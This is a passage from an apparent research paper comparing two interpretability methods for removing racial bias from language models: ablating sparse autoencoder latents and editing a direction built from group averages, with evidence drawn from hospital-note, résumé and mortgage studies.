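One likely reason the results differ is that a direction built from group averages combines many features that differ between the groups, whether or not anyone can name them. Ablating latents removes only the features that someone has recognised as racial, and only where they are active. In the hospital notes, no single race latent had an estimated effect of more than about 0.07 on the yes–no score, so most of the 0.51 gap must have come from elsewhere in the model.

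The belligerence result is compatible with this. Greatly increasing a latent shows that it is enough to change the answer, while ablating it shows whether the answer depended on it. If a model has several routes from race to its answer, increasing one latent can change the answer a lot even when ablating it changes almost nothing.

Editing every layer may matter as much as the choice of unit, because later layers can otherwise recover race from other tokens. Ablation in five layers also failed, which suggests this is not the complete explanation, but that test did not cover every layer. Race may also be entangled with clinical concepts. However, a simple instruction succeeded in four tasks, which suggests that the models could often answer without relying on race. The effect of race may therefore have been separable, and the latents a poor tool for controlling it.

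Editing a larger unit is not sufficient by itself. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions, and the edit still failed when the prompt became a bulleted list. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study comes closest to comparing units on one task. Pushing along a direction changed the model's decisions, while sparse autoencoders revealed no race latent in the same model. But the study only searched for latents and did not intervene on them, and the outputs had no gap for either method to remove.

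None of these studies therefore isolates granularity as the cause. A fair comparison would apply the midpoint edit and latent ablation to the same model, at the same layers, on both the résumés and the hospital notes.
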